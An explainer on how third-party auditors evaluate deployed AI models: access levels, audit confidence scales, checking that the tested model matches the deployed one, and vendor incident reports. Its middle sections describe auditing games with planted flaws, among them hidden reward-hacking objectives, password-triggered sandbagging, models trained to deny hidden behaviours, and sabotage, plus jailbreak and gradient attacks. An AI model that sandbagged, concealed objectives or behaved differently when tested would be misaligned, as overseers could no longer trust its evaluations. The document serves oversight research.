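# What documentation and access third-party auditors need to evaluate deployed AI models

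## What a third-party audit of a deployed model examines

A third-party audit of an AI model checks the vendor's claims about the model against evidence. The vendor is the company that builds the model and sells access to it, and the auditor is a person or organization that is neither the vendor nor its customer. The models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and operate other software. Vendors publish claims about how capable and how safe their models are, and customers, regulators and insurers rely on those claims. Most of the evidence is stored on the vendor's own computers, so the auditor depends heavily on the vendor's cooperation.

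### Audits, evaluations and red-teaming

In accounting, an audit is a review of a business's statements and records to see whether they match the activities they describe. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) starts from that meaning and uses "assurance" for an examination that also covers the processes behind the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. It defines an audit, which can include both, as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Such an audit gives other people grounds to believe that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it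 meets the relevant standards.

Suppose a tester sends 500 dangerous questions to a chat assistant and gets a usable answer to 30 of them. That 6% rate is the result of an evaluation, which measures the model's behaviour. An audit starts when someone compares the rate with the vendor's published figure, checks whether both describe the same product under the same conditions, and looks for records that would explain a gap. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, bases its proposed method on this kind of checking. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines the evaluator's job as verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims.

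Red-teaming is a search for failures. The practice comes from computer security, where testers play the attacker and try whatever might work. The number of failures they find depends on their skill and patience, so it does not by itself give a failure rate. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the aim as covering a system's whole "harm surface" and acknowledges that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red-teaming as one part of a wider testing programme and recommends combining it with the other parts.

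An audit can consist of reviewing a vendor's argument about risk, without attacking the model. In February 2026, the vendor Anthropic published a risk report that included an argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, reviewed that argument. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

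### Who does the auditing

Nonprofits such as METR do much of this auditing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks twelve as partnerships with the company whose model was assessed. The other three had no company involvement, and all cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free access and usage credits.

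Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the British and American governments' own institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. The British institute, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists independent verification of companies' claims as one benefit of outside evaluation, but considers the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. A favourable audit can therefore support only a stated claim under stated conditions.

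Consultancies are newer to the field. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Accenture would evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Financial auditing shows how payment can create a conflict of interest. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the auditor a strong reason to keep the client happy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which is a partial safeguard.

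Academics also test models, mostly with the same access as any user, and a customer such as a bank or hospital may appoint its own tester before buying. *FLARE-AI* (2026) classifies evaluators by independence: first-party evaluators work in-house, second-party evaluators work under contract, and third-party evaluators work independently. A firm that the vendor hires is therefore a second party, even if both describe it as independent. In common usage, any outside evaluator is a third party, so a reader of an audit needs to know who paid for it and on what terms.

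### What happens to one request

Users interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with instructions, filters, tools and account rules. For example, a worried parent or a poisoner could ask a chat assistant which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. The table shows how a typical system handles that question, though vendors arrange the parts differently and some leave parts out.

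| Step | What happens to the question | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Software looks up the account: the user's age, past violations, any special permissions | Nothing, unless the vendor has suspended or restricted the account |
| Input classifier | A separate model scores the question for danger and can stop or divert it | Nothing if the question passes; otherwise a refusal, or an answer from a different model |
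| Router | Software chooses which of several models will answer, by difficulty, cost or risk | Often just a product name, which can cover several models |
| System prompt | The vendor's standing instructions join the question, along with any stored memory of earlier chats | Usually nothing |
| Model | The model writes out some reasoning, then an answer or a refusal | The answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning |
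| Tools | The model may search the web or run code, then continue with the results | A label such as "searching", perhaps some links |
| Output classifier | A further check screens the answer and can withhold it | Nothing if the answer passes; otherwise a refusal, or text that breaks off |

An account rule, either of the two classifiers, or the model's own training can produce the same short apology, so a user or auditor who sees only the screen cannot tell which one produced it.

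In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted. The commentator paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in July many users were convinced that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Within a day, an outside benchmarking firm showed that the model had not changed; a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

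In Anthropic's own attack tests of the successor, Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model, according to paddo. An auditor who tested only the main model, however thoroughly, would have missed all of them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one component as if it were enough to judge the whole. To avoid this, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends accessing the system as end users do, with the same tools, filters and stored memory in place. An audit's result therefore applies only to the particular service tested. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes this a rule for the licensed verifiers it proposes, whose findings should not extend to a developer, a model family or a brand in general.

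### "Our assistant blocks 99% of harmful requests"

Suppose a vendor's website makes a claim about its model's safeguards without specifying which component or method of attack it covers. An auditor would have to settle several things, including these, before testing the claim. Real claims come close to this. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026 after US export controls, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak behind those controls "in over 99% of cases". A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. That figure is more specific than the vendor's claim because it concerns one component and one method of attack.

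An auditor first needs to know the version and date of the system being audited. "Our assistant" could mean last spring's model or today's, and the phone app or the programming interface that business customers use. Vendors change models, prompts and filters often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The vendor's block rate also depends on which requests it counted. The same assistant could block 99% of blunt questions about building bombs but score far lower on a set that includes disguised requests, long conversations and less common languages. The rate leaves out harmless requests, so an assistant that refused everything would score 100% and be useless. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered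 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That last figure includes both justified and mistaken interventions, so an auditor cannot use it to work out how many harmless requests the system stopped.

The number of attempts matters because a determined person will reword a refused question and send it again. A safeguard that blocks 99% of single attempts is weaker than one that stops 99% of attackers who can each make fifty attempts.

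Somebody also had to decide what counted as "blocked". If the assistant declines to give a recipe for a poison but names the ingredients, one grader might record a success and another a failure. If the grader was itself a language model, its verdicts need checking too. Singapore AISI notes that such graders can be inconsistent from run to run and may share the biases of the system under test.

The rate of blocking does not show which component did the blocking. If a classifier did nearly all of it, a customer can learn little from the rate about a version of the product that runs without that classifier.

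Finally, the auditor has to ask what the vendor left out: tests it ran but did not report, types of harm it never tested, and accounts with special permissions. Mythos 5 is a real example of the last category. It shares a model with Fable 5, but a blocking rate for Fable 5 would not apply to it.

### Missed problems and false alarms

An audit can err by passing a system that has a problem or by reporting a problem that the system does not have.

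An audit can miss problems for several reasons. The tests may have been too few or too gentle, and even strong tests can miss things. Brundage and colleagues draw this point from penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a company's network. Getting in easily shows that the defences are weak, but if the experts fail, a real attacker with more time or skill might still succeed. Language models, unlike networks, may also behave differently when tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception, and able to recognise a test, could appear benign during the test and act differently once in use. Tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the habit of testing only the final version shortly before release, because some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the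 company is using the model internally.

False alarms often come from testing the wrong system. An auditor who queries the model through a programming interface that lacks the consumer app's filters may collect dozens of dangerous answers that no app user could obtain. Those answers would seem to be strong evidence against the 99% claim but would be irrelevant to the app. An overly strict grader can also cause false alarms by counting a chemistry lesson as a weapons recipe.

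An audit's false alarms are more likely to be corrected than its mistaken passes. A vendor has every reason to challenge a false alarm, and it holds the records that would disprove one. Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies a formal opportunity to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. Nobody has a comparable incentive to challenge a mistaken pass. The vendor is content with it, and outsiders lack the records to disprove it. Other things equal, one should expect published audits to contain more undetected mistaken passes than undetected false alarms.

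### Why control of the evidence matters

Auditors are even more likely to miss failures because the vendor controls the evidence. The vendor behind the 99% claim might give the auditor 2,000 test transcripts, which are complete records of individual tests, and keep back another 3,000 that contain the failures. Even if all 2,000 are genuine and the auditor confirms the grading of each, the auditor could still miss the failures. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the core difficulty of the most demanding audits. It can arise even when the vendor is honest, because a team that believes in its product may sincerely regard the withheld tests as faulty or out of date.

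Aviation shows the risk of deferring to the company being examined. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived undue pressure from management. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' industry body, reasonably argues that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outside assessment complements their work without replacing it. But those teams also have a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders cannot tell from what the company chooses to publish whether its conclusions reflect that knowledge or that interest. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies present test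 results as evidence of safety, usually without explaining why those results indicate safety.

Even when an auditor negotiates access, the vendor keeps much of the control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests of its models' behaviour. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on any request for further access, and can ask for material to be removed before publication. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

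## Levels of access to a model and what each reveals

A vendor that agrees to an audit must decide how much access to give the auditor. It could provide an ordinary customer login, a version of the model without safety training, or the model's full weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box access, which lets an auditor only send prompts and read answers, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Later proposals have largely kept the paper's terminology.

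A language model's weights are billions of numbers that the developer sets through training. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute intermediate values, called activations, and then a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). An auditor with black-box access sees only the text the model produces. Grey-box access adds some of the internal values, such as the token probabilities. White-box access provides all the internal values and lets the auditor retrain the model. It includes gradients, which measure how much a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as its training data, its code and the vendor's own test results.

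### What black-box testing misses

Nobody can try every prompt, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on a bad behaviour, may respond to a single rare phrase, and a tester who never types that phrase will never see the behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite backdoors and jailbreaks as failures that ordinary test sets tend to miss.

An auditor with only black-box access also cannot test the model and the filter separately. A developer who knows which prompts the auditor will use can train the model to handle those prompts well without fixing the underlying fault.

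Casper and colleagues quote a 2021 submission in which Google, lobbying on the European Union's draft AI law, argued that checking inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify performance than direct access to source code. The argument has some merit for source code, which reveals little about how a language model behaves, but it doesn't justify withholding the weights, which mostly determine that behaviour.

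The paper's case rests on the techniques that each kind of access makes possible. Test sets and hand-written attacks need only queries. Gradient-based attacks, tools that interpret activations, and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) need more than query access. The experiments described below give mixed evidence on whether auditors actually find more problems when they can use these additional techniques.

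### Separating the model, the information and the time

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for vendors to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They divide access into three separate parts: what the evaluator may do with the model, what the vendor discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. They then combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level before.

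| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; versions saved during training; a helpful-only version; raw chain of thought; safety classifiers that the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; the classifiers' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the classifiers |
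| Information | Topics excluded from the training data; system prompt and tools; the vendor's assertions about its own tests; a list of safeguards with performance figures | Detailed test methods; non-public tool configurations; sampling settings | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; the prompts used in safety training |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
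| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Releases with a significant jump in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think that a vendor can sometimes make up for a shortage of model access, information or time by giving an evaluator more of another. For instance, an evaluator who is short of time can use token probabilities to reach a firm result from fewer samples. But they doubt that any of the three can fully replace the others. An evaluator who has the complete training data but can only send prompts will still struggle to find a backdoor, and a week is not long enough to read a thousand pages of internal reports.

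Papers differ on what counts as black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box access. In their paper on auditing AI companies, Brundage and colleagues describe their lowest level of access as black-box and include in it the scores behind the token probabilities. An audit report that says only "grey-box access" is therefore ambiguous, and a list of what the auditor could see and change would be much more useful.

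### What each item lets an auditor find out

AL1 gives auditors a helpful-only model, raw chain of thought and versions saved during training, none of which come with an ordinary login. A helpful-only model is a version without the training to refuse requests. If the public assistant declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is able to. The helpful-only version will try to answer, and the answer shows how much harm the refusals are preventing. Raw chain of thought is the full reasoning text that the model writes before answering. It helps auditors distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to. Versions saved during training can show when a behaviour first appeared.

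The ability to switch off classifiers is the access most relevant to the 99% claim. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests and 10 succeed. The auditor then switches off the classifiers and repeats the test, and 300 succeed. The classifiers had been stopping 290 of the 300 requests that the model would have answered. The claim holds for the full product, but a business customer whose version runs without those classifiers would see a block rate of 70%.

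At AL2, token probabilities show how close the model came to a different answer. Suppose that, for one dangerous request, the model starts with a refusal 98% of the time and with "Sure" 2% of the time. The auditor can read both figures from a single query. An auditor who sees only text would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "Sure" (the chance in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ), or about 3,000 if the true probability were 0.1%. An answer that starts with "Sure" may still be harmless, and a model that reasons first may decide whether to refuse during its reasoning, so the auditor can use the probabilities to choose which requests to investigate but still needs to grade the answers.

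The classifiers' responses can also show whether a harmless-looking request passed the filters easily or only just. Auditors can use fine-tuning to test whether the model still has an ability or a bad behaviour that prompts do not bring out. This matters particularly when customers can fine-tune the model themselves, because they could undo the safety training, by accident or on purpose.

AL3 lets the auditor look at the computation. Researchers commonly train probes, which are simple statistical tests, on activations to flag a property such as deception. With gradients, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a forbidden answer, instead of trying rewordings by hand. The failure of such an attack is stronger evidence of safety than the failure of a hand-written one. Direct access to a classifier lets the auditor test it separately and look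 for whole categories of request that it misses.

For the 99% claim, most of the useful items are at AL1, because the claim is about what the deployed system does. The AL3 items matter more for a claim such as "our model has no hidden objectives", which no number of well-behaved answers can establish. The exception is AL3's full internal transcripts, which would help with any claim because they let the auditor check whether the vendor counted its own failures correctly.

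### Experiments with planted flaws

An auditing game measures how well these methods work. One group of researchers trains a model to have a particular flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game at Anthropic, the flaw was a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it.

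Four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference, and the same people cannot play the game twice. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports a replay in which AI agents replaced the human teams. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Two tools were key to winning, one for interpreting the model's internals and one for searching its training data. Access to training data is a form of outside-the-box access, which vendors rarely discuss alongside access to weights. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may overstate their ability.

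#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught the behaviours through either example conversations or invented documents describing them, then trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

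With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. One forced the model to begin its answer with words the investigator chose. Another made it write the user's next message instead of its own. The third removed the chat format and let the model continue raw text. All three worked well only when a second AI model wrote a large and varied set of prompts for them. Without those prompts, the agent did no better than with chat alone.

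The white-box tools were less effective. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. One tool, meant to make the model more honest by altering its activations, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent then pursued false leads.

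Auditors need more than an ordinary login to use the three best tools. These tools are black-box because they read only text, but they require control over the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, which a chat window does not give. A vendor could grant this control through an API at little risk to its weights, and on this evidence it would help an auditor more than access to activations would. The investigator was a small model, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of tools with less help.

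#### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test, is the hardest case for a black-box auditor because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run at the UK AI Security Institute to see whether auditors could tell the difference. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, "Cedar" on many kinds of task and "Oak" only on certain hacking exercises. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

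The red team made Cedar by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a much smaller model unless a secret password appeared in the prompt, so its wrong answers were the kind a weaker model would give. The auditors, called the blue team, had the weights of all five models, but in the first phase they could not train them or use gradients. They spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and probes, and correctly classified one of the five models. They reported that Cedar was the only one they would be confident deploying.

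In the second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models and had another 80 person-hours. Training Cedar on a single correct worked example raised its scores sharply, and the team's estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one benign model. But they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak and finished with two right out of five, which is still worse than guessing.

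Those totals understate what fine-tuning can do. Later analysis found that training on one correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, as long as the example came from the task on which the model was underperforming. Training on other tasks did not help. Fine-tuning sometimes improved the benign models too, so a jump in scores does not prove sandbagging. That hardly matters to an auditor who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model is, because the auditor needs the improved score in either case.

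The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts, but the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Double negatives could trigger the probes even in a benign model. White-box access is evidently less useful to an auditor who cannot check what the readings mean. The vendor could help by supplying examples of normal behaviour for comparison.

#### When the model does not hide

Black-box methods did much better against a flaw that the model did not try to conceal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work for Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. One researcher reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores alone were enough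 to identify only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and was not visible in the averages.

The auditor was an Anthropic employee who audits real releases, and the test used the company's own tools. An outsider with the same kind of model access might well have done worse.

### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

In all these games, researchers planted the flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws could be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model. Natural flaws arise as a by-product of ordinary training and may be spread more widely through the model.

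Two later papers tested how much the planting method matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) made 61 small models with seven training methods and found that the method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could find a planted behaviour. The behaviour was often harder to find when the researchers mixed the flawed examples into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. They conclude that there is substantial doubt about using such models to judge the tools at all.

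Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the bias can also go in the opposite direction. Crude training can damage a model's general abilities, and one standard tool worked less well on damaged models. This tool reads the model's provisional guess at the next word from its middle layers. Across 19 of the models from the previous study, the correlation between general knowledge and the tool's success was 0.76. A tool that fails in an auditing game may therefore do better on an undamaged model. This makes the modest white-box results in AuditBench harder to interpret, because planting can help such tools by leaving traces but also hinder them by damaging the model.

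The best evidence on natural flaws comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a coding error that a misleading variable name seemed to cause. They asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, then made the edit to check. Some agents could use one of three tools that read the model's activations. Each tool had helped in earlier games with planted flaws, but here no agent with a tool predicted better than one that had only read the transcript.

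Activations can still be useful to an auditor despite this result. Anyone who could send prompts could have settled these questions by running the edit, but auditors use activations mainly when they can't run such an experiment. The behaviours were also simpler than, for example, writing code to fool a grader. But if a tool adds nothing where its answers can be checked, an auditor should be cautious about its answers elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

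The evidence so far for giving auditors fine-tuning access is considerably stronger than the evidence for letting them read activations. A vendor that refuses white-box access but allows fine-tuning, full control of the prompt and a search of the training data still provides most of what has helped auditors in these games.

### The vendor's case against deep access

Vendors have good reasons to refuse access. A model's weights are very expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model without safeguards. Lesser access can also leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer parts of a model's design, including its size, from token probabilities. Access to activations and gradients makes this easier. A leaked list of the classifiers' weaknesses would show attackers how to evade them. Evaluators who work for several vendors may also unintentionally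 pass know-how from one to another.

After workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sorted the dangers of third-party access into seven categories in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. These include theft, tampering with the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. Their report, which the British defence institute RUSI published with support from Google, describes a stalemate in which vendors restrict access because the risks are unclear, and evaluators therefore cannot do their work properly.

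The depth of access is a poor guide to some of these risks. A thief with a stolen login could immediately use the helpful-only model, which is at AL1, for a cyberattack, but would have little use for token probabilities, which are at AL2. A vendor that worries mainly about misuse might reasonably guard the helpful-only model more closely than some of the grey-box items. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by letting vendors choose a different level for each kind of access.

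Auditors can use a model's internals without holding a copy, which is the main reply to the fear of theft. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like on the vendor's computers through a restricted interface but cannot copy the weights. They say this permits every technique that full white-box access does, including fine-tuning and gradient attacks. A determined auditor could still try to reconstruct parts of the model from its outputs, but logs and query limits would make that slower and easier to notice.

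Auditors can also work on the vendor's premises. Charnock and colleagues mention document rooms, escorts and staff screening, which other industries already use. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site work but considered it unfeasible at the time, so they focused on making remote access safe. Their view is now somewhat dated, since Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows that a leading vendor will host outsiders, although reviewing a company's tests differs from inspecting weights.

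A technical alternative is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer in which the auditor's code can run on the vendor's model while neither side reads the other's material. This would protect the auditor's test questions, which a vendor could otherwise train on. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still need all parties online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general must become more efficient before they can handle very large computations reliably.

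The objection about staff time is harder to answer with technology. Someone has to set up accounts, explain internal documents and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms so that each audit doesn't start with a new negotiation, which would reduce the staff time needed but not eliminate it. They think the remaining risks of AL2 are small enough for leading vendors to offer it now. They are more tentative about AL3, and in January 2026 they knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

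### Time as a form of access

An auditor with every item in the table but only three days to use them will probably fall back on standard tests. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues contrast this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. They report in their main text that outside evaluators had one week, and in a footnote that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week. Either period is about a quarter of the code's 20 days or less. As of January 2026, they had found no case in which a leading vendor allowed more than 20 business days.

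In the sandbagging game, the blue team ran out of time for tests that would probably have improved its results. The first phase allowed 160 person-hours, about a working week for a team of four, and the second allowed 80. The team did not get to fine-tune any model on the hacking exercises, and it did not fine-tune one of the benign models at all. Taylor and colleagues later found that these steps would probably have exposed Oak and made the benign model look less suspicious. With both corrections, the team would have judged four models correctly instead of two. For comparison, four people would have 640 person-hours in 20 business days.

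Besides delaying a release, giving auditors more time can mean that they test a version that differs from the final product, because vendors often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. An auditor who starts 20 business days early could spend most of that period on an early version and keep a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would be about 30 business days, longer than the code's period. The comparison is loose because that agreement does not set a deadline before a particular model's release. Still, auditors who stay longer can follow up on surprising results, and much of the success in the games above came from such follow-up.

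### Confidence in the audit of a whole company

The access levels describe what a vendor provides for evaluating one model. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale with a confusingly similar name, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describes how much confidence an audit of a whole company can support. An auditor with AL3 access to one model for six weeks might understand that model very well but know nothing about a second model that the company uses only internally. That audit would support only limited confidence about the company.

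| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, switchable classifiers, some internal information | Obvious dangers and basic failures of safeguards, while taking most of the company's statements on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Careless practice, and selective reporting of favourable test results |
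| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, any process or decision | Subtler errors, with serious attention to possible deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers, short-notice inspections | That the company is not deceiving its auditors in any way that matters |

For the vendor that made the 99% claim, an AAL-1 auditor could report that its own tests over three weeks gave a similar figure, but could not rule out that the vendor had run five versions of the test and published the best result. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the vendor's internal tests and read the records of how it decided to release the product, and would have a fair chance of catching that kind of selection. Even an AAL-2 auditor would probably not detect forged records.

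Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment in protecting trade secrets. They were unsure about the two higher levels, but suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if significant investment began soon. Both depend on tools that do not yet work at the necessary scale, such as cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model.

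At AAL-2, the auditor also develops a statistical signature of the model under test and uses it to confirm that customers are getting the same model. Even the deepest access to a single model does not provide this check.

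## Checking that the model tested is the model customers use

An auditor's results apply to customers only if customers get the system the auditor tested. A vendor can update the product after the test, or give the auditor a login that leads to separate servers. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful, because it would show auditors and users whether earlier third-party results still apply.

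### How the two systems can differ

A snapshot has a fixed name, often with a date in it. Vendors also offer aliases, general names such as "assistant-latest" that they can point to a newer snapshot at any time. An auditor who tests an alias in March and again in June may therefore test two different models without knowing it. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

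Even a named snapshot can give different answers if the vendor changes how it runs the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that would save a vendor money and that users could not detect from the text alone if they affected few requests. The table includes several of these and others that can happen during ordinary maintenance.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | An alias moves from the March snapshot to the June one |
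| Routing | At busy times, some requests go to a smaller model |
| Precision | The vendor stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a form of compression called quantization |
| Effort and memory | The model gets less time to reason, or loses the early part of a long conversation |
| Instructions and filters | The system prompt gains a line, or a classifier gets a new threshold |
| Endpoint | The auditor's login leads to servers with a different configuration |

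A vendor can have a good reason to give an auditor a separate endpoint (the address to which software sends its requests): the auditor may need to switch off the classifiers, which customers should not be able to do. But the vendor could then supply a model variant tuned for the test, as some vendors have done on public leaderboards. An auditor can guard against this by repeating a sample of the tests through an ordinary paid account that the vendor cannot connect to the audit.

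### Faults that a vendor's own tests missed

In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the fault worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud service, which also sells Claude, the fault affected fewer than one request in 250,000, so an auditor who tested there would almost certainly have missed it.

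The other two faults disrupted how the servers chose each token, so Thai characters, for example, could appear in an English answer. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

More complaints followed in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models:

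- On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It explained this in a message inside the product, but Fortune (2026) reported that some paying users of its other apps could not change the setting.
- On 26 March, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, in any session that had once been idle for over an hour.
- On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

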